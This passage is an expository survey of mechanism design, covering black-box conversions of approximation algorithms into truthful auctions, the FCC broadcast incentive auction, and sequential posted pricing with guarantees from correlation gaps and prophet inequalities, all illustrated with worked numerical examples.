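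The redrawn report has the same distribution as the original, so the other buyers' chances of winning don't change. The seller can therefore repair every buyer's rule separately and at the same time. If the seller always entered 60 instead of redrawing, the algorithm would receive 60 too often and the others' chances could change. The repair also raises welfare in the example, where the buyer's average contribution goes from 32.67 to 34 because the chance of winning falls at 60 and rises by the same amount at 100.

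With more values, the seller has to choose which ones to group together. Hartline and Lucier plot the running total of the chance of winning, from the lowest values to the highest, and find the largest convex curve that lies on or below it. The seller groups the values in each stretch where the convex curve is below the running total. Myerson ironed virtual values in a similar way, but here the seller irons the buyer's chance of winning.

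### From welfare to revenue

The same argument works for revenue if the algorithm receives ironed virtual values instead of values. Grouping reports shifts the chance of winning from lower ironed virtual values to higher ones, so the average ironed virtual surplus can't fall. The chance of winning also stays constant wherever Myerson's ironing requires it, so the surplus still equals revenue. An algorithm that finds a fraction α of the highest virtual surplus on average therefore gives a mechanism that earns almost α of the optimal revenue, even if the algorithm isn't monotone. Hartline and Lucier (2015), in *Non-optimal Mechanism Design*, state that the conversion leaves both welfare and revenue at least as high.

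The seller must iron the virtual values before running the algorithm, because Hartline and Lucier show that repairing the chances of winning afterwards generally gives a different auction. In the ironing example, each of the two bidders has value 10, 3 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The raw virtual values are 10, −4 and 1.75, so an exact search never serves a bidder with value 3. Grouping the reports of 2 and 3 afterwards makes the auction truthful, but the object still goes unsold when the search receives two 3s. Expected revenue is 2.79, compared with 2.80 for Myerson's auction.

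### What the repair costs

Because the repaired mechanism is truthful only in the Bayesian sense, a buyer who knew the others' reports might still gain by lying. The algorithm's guarantee also holds only on average after the repair. In one of Hartline and Lucier's examples, the seller can serve both buyers, and the original algorithm always gets at least 10/11 of the best total value. When the buyers' values are 100 and 10, it serves only the first. The repaired mechanism serves the first buyer half the time and the second buyer the other half, for an average of 55 out of 110.

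The seller usually can't calculate each buyer's chance of winning and has to estimate it by running the algorithm on random values. Hartline and Lucier's bound on the running time grows with the fifth powers of the number of buyers and of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss when values lie between 0 and 1. This bound is polynomial but hardly practical, since ten buyers and a loss of 0.1 already give 10¹⁰ before constants and logarithms.

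The estimates are never exact, so a buyer's chance of winning can still dip slightly as their report rises. To remove these dips, the seller occasionally ignores the algorithm, picks one buyer at random, and serves that buyer with a probability that rises in steps with their report. The steps are large enough to outweigh the errors, so the auction is exactly truthful in the Bayesian sense.

Payments are also random and follow a method from Archer and colleagues. Suppose a winner has reported 80. The seller picks a random lower report, say 30, and runs the algorithm again with new random values for the other buyers. If the buyer loses, they pay 80. If they win, the seller runs the algorithm with the report of 80 until the buyer wins again, counts the runs, and charges 80 minus 80 times that count. A count of three gives a payment of −160, so the seller pays the winner 160. The average payment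 is exactly what Myerson's lemma requires, and no buyer pays more than their reported value, but a real seller might not accept payments that vary this much.

### Exact truthfulness without exact probabilities

The trick with the steps works for buyers with one secret number. For buyers with several, earlier repairs were only approximately truthful, so a buyer could still gain a little by lying. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) gives an exactly truthful repair for these buyers.

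A Bernoulli factory is a procedure that uses a coin with an unknown chance of heads to produce a new coin whose chance is an exact function of the old one. For example, if a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, flipping it twice and calling the result heads only if both flips are heads gives a probability of exactly p², without estimating p. However, no such procedure can double every p up to and including 1/2, because at p = 1/2 the new coin would always have to land heads, and no finite number of flips can ensure that.

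The repair has to choose among several random outcomes according to the buyer's expected value for each, which the seller can only sample. Dughmi and colleagues use a race between coins, in which the seller repeatedly picks an outcome at random and flips its coin until one lands heads. If the coins for two outcomes land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.6, the race picks those outcomes with probability exactly 1/4 and 3/4. The full method picks each outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with the buyer's expected value for it. This exactly maximizes the buyer's expected value plus a small bonus for randomness. Payments can account for the bonus so that the buyer has no reason to lie, and welfare falls only slightly.

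*Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* (Cai and Daskalakis, 2013) shows how to turn an approximation algorithm for welfare into a mechanism that earns the same fraction of the optimal revenue when each buyer has several private values. It assumes that a buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items. Cai and colleagues extend this result to other kinds of buyers, and *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) makes the resulting mechanism exactly truthful in the Bayesian sense.

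### Limits when the seller doesn't know the distributions

All these general repairs use the distributions of values. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) describes an earlier result by Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier for sellers who don't know these distributions. No fast repair can make every algorithm truthful in dominant strategies and roughly preserve its worst-case guarantee if the repair can learn which buyers can be served together only by running the algorithm on reports it chooses. This holds even when each buyer has only one secret number. Pass and Seth later proved a similar limit, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for repairs that know which buyers can be served together.

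A seller who doesn't know the distributions of bidders' values can use a method by Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov, which loses a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest values. If values range from 1 to 1,000, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 10.

In one broad family of mechanisms that are truthful in dominant strategies, the seller effectively picks the best lottery from a fixed list for the reported values. Gergatsouli and colleagues proved that any fast repair of this kind must sometimes reduce average welfare by a factor of about n^(1/4), where n is the number of buyers, even if the distributions are known. They conjectured that the same is true of every fast repair that is truthful in dominant strategies.

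These results apply only to repairs that must work for every algorithm. They don't prevent a seller from designing a monotone algorithm for a particular sale, as Briest and colleagues did for limited capacity.

### The US broadcast incentive auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an auction with an NP-hard problem at every step. The FCC bought broadcasting rights from television stations, moved the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sold the freed spectrum to mobile-phone companies. Each station that stayed on air needed a channel that didn't interfere with neighbouring stations. Deciding whether a given group of stations fits into the remaining channels is a version of the NP-hard problem of colouring a map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The problem involved nearly 3,000 stations in the United States and Canada and over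 two million restrictions on pairs of stations.

Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, economists who worked on the design, analysed the purchase as an auction with falling offers. The FCC made each station an opening offer and lowered it round by round. A station that found its offer too low could refuse and stay on air. Before lowering an offer, the FCC's software checked whether that station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside the stations that had already refused. If the station couldn't fit, its offer froze and it sold at that price.

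Suppose three neighbouring stations would sell for 40, 60 and 90 million dollars, and only one channel is left for them. The offers start at 100 million and fall together. Just below 90 million, the third station refuses and takes the channel. That leaves no channel for the other two, so the FCC buys them for about 90 million each. A station can't gain by refusing early or holding on too long, because its own value affects only when it leaves the auction, not the price at which its offer would freeze.

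If the software can't find an answer in time, the FCC treats the station as one that doesn't fit and freezes its offer. The FCC may then buy the station unnecessarily or pay too much for it, but the remaining stations still fit and no station has a new reason to lie. The software ran eight algorithms in parallel and, in its developers' simulations, solved more than 95% of the checks within the time allowed.

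The FCC made opening offers of up to 900 million dollars. It set them in proportion to the square root of the product of the population a station served and the number of other stations it could interfere with, rather than using virtual values. For the same population, stations that could interfere with more others therefore got higher offers and were more likely to sell, much as the square-root rule favours buyers with small bundles.

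The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz. At the stations' frozen offers, this would have cost 86.4 billion dollars, but the phone companies bid only 23.1 billion. The FCC reduced its target three times, to 84 megahertz. It then paid 10.05 billion dollars to 175 stations, and the phone companies paid 19.8 billion, of which more than 7 billion went to the US Treasury. The software's builders also tested the falling offers on a simulated problem small enough to solve exactly, and the offers chose a nearly optimal set of stations.

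## The reasons given for simpler mechanisms

A seller can also use sequential posted pricing instead of an auction. The seller approaches buyers one at a time and offers each a take-it-or-leave-it price fixed in advance, as long as there is still room to serve them. The researchers who first studied these prices gave reasons other than the difficulty of computing Myerson's auction, which is the usual explanation and is true of some later papers.

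### The claim in later papers

Agarwal and colleagues most directly attribute the interest in simpler mechanisms to the difficulty of computing Myerson's. They consider a seller who can serve only certain groups of buyers, call Myerson's mechanism "computationally hard to implement", and conclude that researchers have "therefore" focused on simpler mechanisms that come close to it.

One of them, Viswanath Nagarajan, had made a similar argument with Gupta in 2013. They pointed out that Myerson's auction is hard to compute when feasible sets must satisfy three or more matroid limits at once, as when each customer of the tutoring agency wants a particular tutor, room and instrument. Their reason for preferring a simpler mechanism was speed. Earlier papers had proved that good prices exist for such sales, but the prices a computer could find in polynomial time guaranteed a much smaller share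 of the optimum. Gupta and Nagarajan found a fast method that avoids most of this loss.

Adamczyk, Sviridenko and Ward (2014), in *Submodular Stochastic Probing on Matroids*, improved on that method but gave a milder reason for using posted prices, writing only that optimal mechanisms "sometimes might be impractical".

The difficulty of computing Myerson's auction is a reason to use simpler mechanisms in only some of the sales that Agarwal and colleagues covered in 2026. Their results apply to sales with at most a fixed number of buyers, to matroids, and to combinations of several limits. In the first two, the seller can run Myerson's auction quickly by taking the buyers with the highest virtual values first. Only the third includes sales where choosing the winners is NP-hard.

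### Hotel rooms and imaginary bidders

Chawla and colleagues, whom Agarwal and colleagues credit with introducing sequential posted prices, described their work as "unrelated to the standard computational questions" of their field. They explained that most researchers in the field studied sales in which the incentives are well understood and the best allocation is hard to compute, while they were interested in the opposite case.

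The main example is a conference whose organizers assign hotel rooms to visitors. The assignment is an easy matching problem, but Myerson's theory doesn't cover visitors who have a separate value for each room.

One solution is to imagine that each visitor is several people, one for each room, who bid against each other. Each imaginary bidder has only one secret number, so Myerson's auction works for them. The extra competition makes its revenue an upper limit on what the organizers can earn from the real visitors. Real visitors don't bid against themselves, so an auction that relied on this competition would fail in practice. Fixed prices don't rely on it, so the organizers can use them unchanged. Each visitor takes the available room that gives them the largest profit at its fixed price.

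Suppose there is one visitor, who needs one room and can choose between two. The visitor's value for each is independently uniform on 0 to 100. The upper limit on revenue is 41.67, which is what a second-price auction with a reserve of 50 would bring in from two imaginary bidders competing to be served. The organizers can charge 57.74 for either room. The visitor buys if at least one value is above that price, which happens two thirds of the time, so revenue is 38.49, or 92% of the upper limit.

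To find the prices in this approach, the seller draws random values from the buyers' distributions, runs Myerson's auction on them, and repeats this many times. Chawla and colleagues say that this takes more computation than running Myerson's auction once on the real buyers. If choosing the winners is hard, the seller has to do it hundreds or thousands of times. The advantage is that the seller does all this work before the sale. When the buyers arrive, the seller only has to quote prices and check whether there is still room.

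### Motives before and after 2009

Chawla and colleagues also cited earlier researchers on posted prices. Sandholm and Gilpin, in *Sequences of Take-It-or-Leave-It Offers*, wanted auctions that come close to the optimum without asking buyers to reveal their full values. They proved that buyers do best to respond honestly if each gets at most one offer. With several offers, a buyer with value 80 might gain by refusing a price of 60 if they expect a later offer of 40. In several of the paper's examples, a few offers were enough to bring the seller close to the optimum.

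In *Posted Prices vs. Negotiations*, Blumrosen and Holenstein (2008) started from the view that asking everyone for their exact value is impractical in many large markets. They found that as the number of buyers grows, revenue from a well-chosen personal price for each buyer can approach that of the optimal auction, but a single price for everyone does worse. The difference between personal prices and a single price is small with two buyers whose values are uniform on 0 to 100. Offering the object to the first buyer for 62.5 and, if the first declines, to the second for 50 earns 39.06 on average, compared with 38.49 for the best single price and 41.67 for the optimal auction.

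In 2007, Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Sandholm considered sellers, such as online ticket vendors, who must deal with buyers as they arrive. They connected this problem to prophet inequalities, which are guarantees for someone who must accept or reject random values one by one.

Blumrosen and Holenstein studied the sale of a single object, where choosing the winner takes only a comparison, so NP-hardness can't have been their reason for turning to posted prices.

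Computation appears among the motives soon afterwards. Yan (2010) writes in *Mechanism Design via Correlation Gap* that optimal mechanisms often suffer from "complicated formats or severe computational overhead". As an example of a complicated format, Yan notes that buyers must commit themselves to the auction process even when only one object is for sale. The example of overhead is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, the general form of the second-price auction, in which the seller serves the group of buyers with the highest total value and each winner pays for the harm they do to the others. The VCG auction maximizes welfare rather than revenue, so it differs from Myerson's auction, but both involve the same packing problem.

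Hartline's *Approximation in Mechanism Design* (2010) gives three main reasons for studying mechanisms that are only nearly optimal. The optimal mechanism depends on fine details of the buyers' distributions, it requires the seller to know more about those distributions than is realistic, and there is no general theory of it for buyers with several private values. Hartline also mentions, as one criticism among several, that finding the optimum is often computationally intractable. Hartline was one of Chawla's co-authors, so that group probably had these reasons in mind.

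### Why sellers rarely use VCG auctions

Chawla and colleagues cite a paper about VCG auctions to support their claim that sellers rarely use optimal auctions. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) ask why economists admire the VCG design so much but sellers use it so little. They conclude that its complexity when bidders want packages of items "cannot be the whole explanation". Buyers of school milk in Chile and bus services in London have used other package auctions, so VCG auctions of a similar size should have been feasible too.

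They put more weight on low revenue. Suppose a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 will pay 2 billion dollars for the pair but nothing for one alone, and bidders 2 and 3 will each pay 2 billion for a single licence. The VCG auction gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3. Bidder 2 pays nothing because the other bidders' total value is 2 billion whether or not bidder 2 takes part. The same is true of bidder 3, so the government collects nothing. If bidder 3 had not bid, the government would have collected 2 billion.

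Losing bidders can also exploit the rules. If bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only half a billion each, they should lose to bidder 1. But if both bid 2 billion, they both win and again pay nothing. A single bidder can do the same by registering under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear if every bidder sees the items as substitutes. Here they arise because bidder 1 wants both licences or neither.

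Myerson's auction has reserve prices, which prevent revenue from falling to zero in such cases, but it doesn't stop losers from colluding. In the example of the two flights, suppose buyer 1, who wants both legs, again reports 200, for a virtual value of 100. Buyers 2 and 3 have values of 70, with virtual values of 40. If everyone is honest, buyer 1 wins and pays 190. If buyers 2 and 3 both report 100, their virtual values add up to 200 and they win. Given the other's report, each needed a virtual value of only zero to win, so each pays 50 and makes a profit of 20. The seller collects 100 instead of 190.

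### What buyers gain from fixed prices

Buyers 2 and 3 have no reason to exaggerate their values when the price is fixed. If the seller asks 75 for each leg, both decline, and nothing they claim about their values will lower the price.

Chawla and colleagues list several other advantages of posted prices. The buyer's decision is trivial, because they only have to check whether the price is higher than their value. Someone offered a price of 150 does not need to work out whether the object is worth 170 or 190 to them, and accepting reveals only that it is worth at least 150. Buyers also find out at once whether they will be served, without waiting for other bids. Chawla and colleagues think these advantages help to explain why posted prices are so common and optimal auctions so rare.

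Simple posted prices can earn less than the optimal auction. For example, if a hotel has one room and two visitors whose values for it are uniformly distributed between 100 and 200, the optimal auction is a second-price auction, which earns 133 on average. The best posted prices are 150 for the first visitor and, if they decline, 100 for the second. These prices earn 125 on average, or 94% of the optimum.

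Collusion is still possible but limited, because the first visitor can help the second only by turning down a room they would have liked to buy, giving up their own profit. This protection fails if the visitors can pay each other. Suppose the first values the room at 155 and the second at 180. The first would gain 5 by buying at 150. If they decline, the second buys at 100 and gains 80, part of which could go to the first as a reward. The seller then receives 100 instead of 150.

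When buyers choose among several items, the decision is simple only if each buyer sees all the available options at once. In some of the mechanisms of Chawla and colleagues, the seller offers the items one at a time and may return to the same buyer later. A visitor might then turn down one room in the hope of a better one, which could be gone by the time they are asked again. The revenue guarantee for these mechanisms holds however buyers make this choice.

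### A simple auction that is hard to run

Auctions with reserve prices are another simple alternative to Myerson's auction, besides posted prices. Hartline and Roughgarden (2009), in *Simple versus Optimal Mechanisms*, noticed that sellers use reserve prices in much more complicated sales than those for which Myerson's theory recommends them, and asked how much revenue sellers lose by doing so. *Simple, Optimal and Efficient Auctions* mentions another motive for their work, the "somewhat peculiar format" of Myerson's auction when bidders differ.

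Their mechanism is a VCG auction with a reserve price for each buyer, equal to the best price to charge that buyer alone. The seller discards every bid below its reserve, serves the feasible group of remaining buyers with the highest total value, and charges each winner their VCG payment or their reserve, whichever is higher. On the two flights, the reserves are 150 for buyer 1 and 50 for each of the others. If the bids are 200, 80 and 90, buyer 1 wins, because 200 is more than 80 + 90 = 170, and pays 170. Myerson's auction would serve buyers 2 and 3 and collect only 130, though it earns more on average.

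Hartline and Roughgarden prove that the auction with reserves earns at least half the optimal revenue under any downward-closed limits on service, provided that the discount (1 − F(v))/f(v) never grows as the value v rises. This condition is slightly stronger than regularity, and uniform and exponential distributions both meet it.

The 1/2 comes from bounding the winners' total value. At the reserve price r, the virtual value is zero, so the discount from value to virtual value is exactly r. Above r, the discount is at most r, so a winner's value is at most their virtual value plus r. Summed over all the winners, the virtual values equal the auction's revenue on average, and the reserves add up to at most the revenue because every winner pays at least their reserve. The winners' total value is therefore at most twice the revenue, on average. The winners in Myerson's auction also meet their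 reserves, so the auction with reserves could have chosen them, and their total value can't be higher than that of the winners it did choose. Since they never pay more than their values, the optimal revenue is at most twice that of the auction with reserves.

For buyers A and B, this is the auction with separate reserves of 50 and 100. Its revenue of 62.5 is 97% of the optimum, far above the guarantee.

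If the seller must set the same reserve for everyone, as on eBay, the guarantee for one object and regular distributions falls to 1/4. An example from Hartline shows that no guarantee better than 1/2 is possible. One buyer's value is exactly 10, and the other accepts any price p of 10 or more with probability 10/p. Offering the object to the second buyer for 1,000, and otherwise selling it to the first for 10, earns 19.9 on average. With a common reserve of 10, the second buyer always wins and pays 10. With any higher reserve, only the second buyer can win, and average revenue is still 10. Hartline suggests that eBay would have changed its auction if it were very far from optimal, but a guarantee of 1/4 still allows a large loss.

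A seller who doesn't know the distributions can look for more bidders instead of setting reserves. Bulow and Klemperer show that, with identical bidders and a regular distribution, a second-price auction with one extra bidder and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction without that bidder. When values are uniform on 0 to 100, a second-price auction with three bidders and no reserve earns 50 on average, compared with 41.67 for two bidders and the best reserve. Hartline and Roughgarden show that, if every buyer has a duplicate who could take their place, a VCG auction without reserves earns at least 1/3 of the original optimum. This result again requires the condition on the discount.

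All these auctions have simple rules, but they can be as hard to run as Myerson's. The seller still has to find the feasible group of buyers with the highest total value. When buyers want bundles of items, as in some of Hartline and Roughgarden's examples, this is the same NP-hard packing problem, with values in place of virtual values. In a later survey, Roughgarden treats the loss from simple rules and the loss from limited computing power as separate questions. Chawla and colleagues had already noted that auctions of this kind probably share the practical drawbacks of the optimal one.

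## Prices set from the optimal auction's winning probabilities

To sell at posted prices, the seller needs a price for each buyer and an order in which to approach them. Chawla and colleagues take both from Myerson's auction:

1. For each buyer, find q, the probability that Myerson's auction would serve them. This is an average over everyone's possible values, including the buyer's own, so the seller can estimate it before the sale.
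2. Set the buyer's price p so that they accept it with probability q.
3. Approach the buyers in order, from the highest price to the lowest.
4. Skip any buyer whom the seller cannot serve alongside those who have already bought.

For example, take buyers A and B, whose values are uniform on 0 to 100 and 0 to 200. In Myerson's auction, A wins when A's virtual value is positive and higher than B's. A's virtual value is positive half the time, and when it is, it beats B's with probability 0.625, so A wins with probability 0.3125. Similar arithmetic gives 0.4375 for B. Each buyer's price is set so that the buyer accepts it with the same probability, which gives 68.75 for A and 112.50 for B.

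The seller first offers B the item at 112.50. B accepts with probability 0.4375, so this offer earns 112.50·0.4375 = 49.22 on average. If B declines, the seller offers A the item at 68.75. A accepts with probability 0.3125, so this offer earns 68.75·0.3125 = 21.48 on average. B declines with probability 0.5625, so the expected revenue is 49.22 + 0.5625·21.48 = 61.30, which is 95% of the optimal revenue of 64.58.

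Setting A's price to 50 would raise revenue to 63.28. A is the last buyer the seller reaches, so the seller should charge the best price for A alone. But the recipe has the advantage of a guarantee for whole classes of sales.

### An upper limit on the optimal revenue

The guarantee compares the revenue from the posted prices with an upper limit on the revenue from Myerson's auction. If the distributions are regular, that limit is the sum of p·q over all buyers.

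The argument bounds the revenue from each buyer separately. Myerson's auction serves A 31.25% of the time, and its revenue from A depends on A's virtual value when it does. Suppose the seller could choose which of A's values to serve, as long as A still won 31.25% of the time. A's virtual value rises with A's value, so the seller would serve the highest 31.25% of values by charging 68.75. This would earn 21.48 on average, the most the seller could get from A at that winning probability. The auction earns only 16.67 from A because it sometimes serves A at a value of 55, when B's value is low, and sometimes turns A away at 90, when B's value is high. For B, the limit is 49.22 and the auction earns 47.92. The two limits add up to 70.70.

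A seller with one object can't earn 70.70, because A and B would sometimes both accept. A seller who only had to serve at most one buyer per sale on average could earn that much by serving everyone who accepts. That seller would serve 0.75 buyers per sale on average, but sometimes two. Researchers call this easier problem the ex ante relaxation.

Yan points out that the same guarantees hold if the seller uses the probabilities that maximize the sum of p·q in the easier problem instead of those from Myerson's auction. For A and B, this gives a probability of 1/2 each and prices of 50 and 100, which is the sequence that earns 62.50.

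### Random prices for irregular distributions

When a distribution needs ironing, a single price may be a poor way to sell with probability q. With the two bidders whose values are 10, 3 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, Myerson's auction always sells the object, and if it breaks ties with a coin toss, each bidder wins half the time. But a bidder accepts a price of 3 with probability 0.2 and always accepts a price of 2, so no fixed price sells to a bidder half the time.

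The seller can mix the prices at the two ends of the ironed stretch. If the price is 2 with probability 4/9 and 10 with probability 5/9, a bidder who gets the chance to buy does so half the time and pays 1.44 on average. Offering a price of 2 with probability 1/2 also sells half the time but earns only 1 on average. No way of selling to this bidder half the time earns more than 1.44, so 1.44 replaces p·q in the upper limit.

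If each bidder gets a random price of this kind, the seller earns 1.44 + 0.5·1.44 = 2.17 on average, compared with 2.80 from Myerson's auction. Malec (2014), in *Approximations in Bayesian Mechanism Design for Multi-Parameter Settings*, notes that the seller does at least as well by drawing all the prices first and then approaching the bidders from the highest price down. Doing so raises revenue to 2.36 in this example.

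The seller can use fixed prices instead of random ones. The expected revenue from random prices is an average over the possible lists of prices, so at least one list earns at least that much. In the example, offering 10 to one bidder and then 2 to the other earns 2.80, the same as Myerson's auction.

### At least half the optimum in a matroid

When the feasible sets form a matroid, setting prices from the optimal auction's winning probabilities earns at least half the revenue of Myerson's auction. Chawla and colleagues prove this by counting the offers that the seller couldn't make.

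If the seller made an offer to every buyer, even those it could no longer serve, each would accept with probability q, and the seller would earn the sum of p·q on average, the upper limit. The real sequence earns less only because earlier sales block some buyers. The seller loses p·q on average for each blocked buyer, because whether a buyer is blocked depends only on the earlier buyers' values.

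The blocked buyers' winning probabilities can't have a large sum. For any group of buyers, the q's sum to the average number of them that Myerson's auction serves, which is at most the largest number of them that the seller can serve together.

After j buyers have bought, those buyers and everyone they block form a group. In a matroid, the seller can serve at most j members of this group together. If a set of j + 1 members were feasible, then by the definition of a matroid one of them could be added to the j who have already bought, but everyone else in the group is blocked. So the q's in the group add up to at most j.

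Suppose the seller has two units and sells them for 90 and 70. The first sale blocks nobody. The second blocks all the remaining buyers, but their prices are at most 70 and their q's add up to at most 2, so the seller loses at most 140, which is less than the 160 collected. Now suppose the seller instead has one licence for the north, sold for 90, and one for the south, sold for 70. The northern sale might block all the other northern buyers, but their q's add up to at most 1, so that loss is at most 90. In the same way, the loss in the south is at most 70.

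The general case works the same way. The first j sales block buyers whose q's add up to at most j, and nobody blocked by a sale has a higher price than the buyer who made it. The loss is therefore greatest when each sale blocks buyers with a total probability of 1 at its own price, and even then it only equals the revenue collected. On average, then,

sum of p·q = revenue + loss ≤ 2·revenue.

Since Myerson's auction earns at most the sum of p·q, the posted prices earn at least half as much.

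The proof depends on the order in which the seller approaches buyers. If the seller started with low prices, a sale at 10 could prevent a sale at 1,000.

The result also covers VCG auctions with reserve prices in matroids when distributions are irregular, a case Hartline and Roughgarden had left open after proving guarantees for regular distributions. Chawla and colleagues show that a VCG auction that uses the posted prices as its reserves always collects at least as much as the posted prices do. In a matroid, both procedures serve the same number of buyers. If the auction serves a buyer whom the posted prices would have missed, that buyer has displaced someone willing to pay their own posted price, and so pays at least the displaced buyer's price.

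### The correlation gap

Yan raised the guarantee for matroids from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, by analyzing how much the seller loses when buyers decide independently.

Suppose four buyers compete for one object in Myerson's auction, and exactly one of them wins each time, each with probability 1/4. The seller could instead offer every buyer a price of 100, which each accepts independently with probability 1/4. All four would then decline 32% of the time, and two or more would be willing to buy 26% of the time. The seller would make a sale 68% of the time and earn 68 on average, compared with an upper limit of 100.

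In the general case, define the worth of a set of buyers as the most the seller could collect by serving a feasible subset of them at their posted prices. The winners of Myerson's auction can always be served together, so their average worth is the sum of p·q. The average worth of the set of buyers willing to pay their posted prices is exactly the recipe's average revenue, because approaching buyers from the highest price down is a greedy selection, which finds the best total in a matroid. Each buyer has the same probability of being in either set. The sets differ only in that whether one buyer wins can depend on the others, while buyers' willingness to pay is independent.

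The correlation gap measures the loss from this difference. It is the smallest ratio between the average worth of an independent set and that of a coordinated one, when each buyer is as likely to be in one as in the other. Yan applied an earlier result that this ratio is at least 1 − 1/e whenever worth has diminishing returns, meaning that a buyer adds no more to a set than to any smaller set within it. Matroids have this property. With one object, a buyer with a price of 90 adds 90 to an empty set but only 20 to a set containing a buyer with a price of 70.

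To see where 1/e comes from, imagine that the willing buyers turn up at random during one hour, and that each buyer turns up at a steady rate of q per hour. At any moment, compare the buyers who have turned up so far with a set of winners drawn separately from Myerson's auction. Adding all those winners at once would bring the worth up to at least the worth of the winners alone. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each winner separately come to at least as much. Buyers turn up at the same rates at which they appear among the winners, so the worth rises, on average, at least as fast as this:

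rise per hour ≥ (sum of p·q) − (worth so far).

The shortfall shrinks at an hourly rate at least equal to its current size. When the worth has reached 40% of the sum, for example, it is rising at a rate of at least 60% of the sum per hour. After an hour, the shortfall is at most 1/e of its original size, so the worth is at least 1 − 1/e of the sum. Each buyer turns up within the hour with probability less than q, so the real set of willing buyers is worth at least as much.

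The argument fails when returns increase. In the example of the two flights, suppose buyer 1 wants both legs at a price of 100, and buyers 2 and 3 each want a different leg at 90. Adding buyer 3 to a set with only buyer 1 adds nothing, but adding buyer 3 to the set of buyers 1 and 2 raises its worth from 100 to 180.

### Selling k identical units

For k identical units, Yan calculated the guarantee exactly. The recipe earns at least this fraction of the optimum:

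1 − kᵏ/(eᵏ·k!).

The guaranteed share of the optimal auction's expected revenue is 0.63 for one unit, 0.73 for two, 0.87 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. For k units it is close to 1 − 1/√(2πk), so the guarantee improves as the supply grows, even if every buyer has a different value distribution.

The worst case has a very large number of buyers who face the same price and accept it with small, equal probabilities that add up to k. Spreading the probability evenly over many buyers is worst because it makes demand less predictable. With one unit for sale, a buyer who is sure to accept always produces a sale, but two buyers who each independently accept half the time produce a sale only 75% of the time.

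With two units, the number of willing buyers in the worst case averages 2, but no buyer is willing 13.5% of the time, only one is willing 27.1% of the time, and two or more are willing 59.4% of the time. The seller sells 0.271·1 + 0.594·2 = 1.46 units on average, which is 0.73 of the two units that Myerson's auction could sell. With a hundred units, the number of willing buyers typically varies by about ten around its average, so the seller usually sells almost everything.

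### Better prices than the recipe's

The recipe can lose this much. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which many buyers compete for one object and each has a value that is almost certainly 1. Myerson's auction sells almost every time, and each of n buyers wins with a probability of about 1/n. A buyer would almost always accept a price of 1, so to match that probability the recipe offers it to each buyer only about one time in n. With ten buyers, about 35% of the time nobody gets an offer and the object goes unsold. The seller could have earned almost 1 by offering the price to everyone in turn.

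Beyhaghi, Golrezaei and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Approximations for Posted Price Mechanisms, Second Price Auctions and Free-Order Prophets*, use this observation to improve the guarantee. Their seller uses whichever of two pricing methods earns more. The first charges every buyer the best single price. The second imitates Myerson's auction by drawing random values for a buyer's rivals and charging the price the buyer would have faced against them. A single price does well when the auction nearly always sells at about the same price, which is when the imitation does badly. When the auction's prices vary widely, the imitation does better than its worst case. The better of the two methods earns at least 0.654 of the optimum for one unit, 0.743 for two and 0.881 for ten.

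Proving a guarantee better than 1 − 1/e requires comparing revenue directly with that of Myerson's auction, because 1 − 1/e is the best possible guarantee against the ex ante relaxation. Suppose a seller has one object and 100 buyers, each of whom independently has a value of 1 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0. The relaxation only requires that the seller serve at most one buyer on average, so the seller can serve every buyer with a value of 1 and earn 1 in expectation. But about 37% of the time nobody has a value of 1, so even Myerson's auction earns only about 0.63.

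For one object, *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D.* (Peng and Tang, 2026) proves a guarantee of 0.745 when the seller chooses the order of the buyers. No method can guarantee more than 0.7455, because that is the limit when many buyers have the same distribution and the order makes no difference. Peng and Tang state their result for a gambler who sees random values one by one and can keep only one, but earlier work by Correa and others shows that such guarantees also hold for posted prices. Their method gives each buyer a random arrival time and a threshold that depends on it, chosen so that a buyer's probability of winning with any given value is exactly 0.745 times the probability that this value is the highest.

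Progress on other matroids has been slower. *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (Husić, Koh and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the correlation gap that depends on the most buyers the seller can serve and the size of the smallest group the seller cannot serve together. If the seller has 8 licences and can sell at most 3 per region, these numbers are 8 and 4, and the bound is 0.635, barely more than 1 − 1/e. Without regional limits, they are 8 and 9, and the bound is 0.860. The paper also proves that, for any given matroid, the correlation gap is worst when all the prices are equal.

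If all buyers have the same distribution, there is a better guarantee. *Prophet Secretary for Matroids and XOS Valuations* (2026) reaches 0.6767 for matroids when the buyers arrive in random order, which a seller who controls the order can always arrange.

### Pairings and small bundles

The argument about blocked buyers also works for some settings that aren't matroids, but with a weaker guarantee. Suppose there is one copy of each item and every buyer wants a bundle of at most p items. (From here on, p is a number of items or limits, not a price.) A sale blocks only buyers who want an item in the winner's bundle. The q's of the buyers who want any given item add up to at most 1, because Myerson's auction can give it to only one of them. Each sale therefore blocks buyers whose q's add up to at most p, and none of them has a higher price than the winner.

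The seller's average loss is then at most p times the revenue collected, so the recipe earns at least 1/(p + 1) of the optimum. Chawla and colleagues prove the same fraction for the intersection of p matroids. The tutoring agency has one limit for tutors and one for rooms, so p = 2 and the recipe earns at least 1/3 of the optimum.

The guarantee for the two flights is also 1/3, since no buyer wants more than two legs. If buyer 1's value is again uniform on 0 to 300 and the others' on 0 to 100, Myerson's auction serves buyer 1 with probability 0.417 and each of the others with probability 0.3125. The recipe therefore offers both legs to buyer 1 for 175. If buyer 1 declines, it offers buyers 2 and 3 one leg each for 68.75. This earns 97.98 on average, which is 94% of the 103.82 that Myerson's auction earns.

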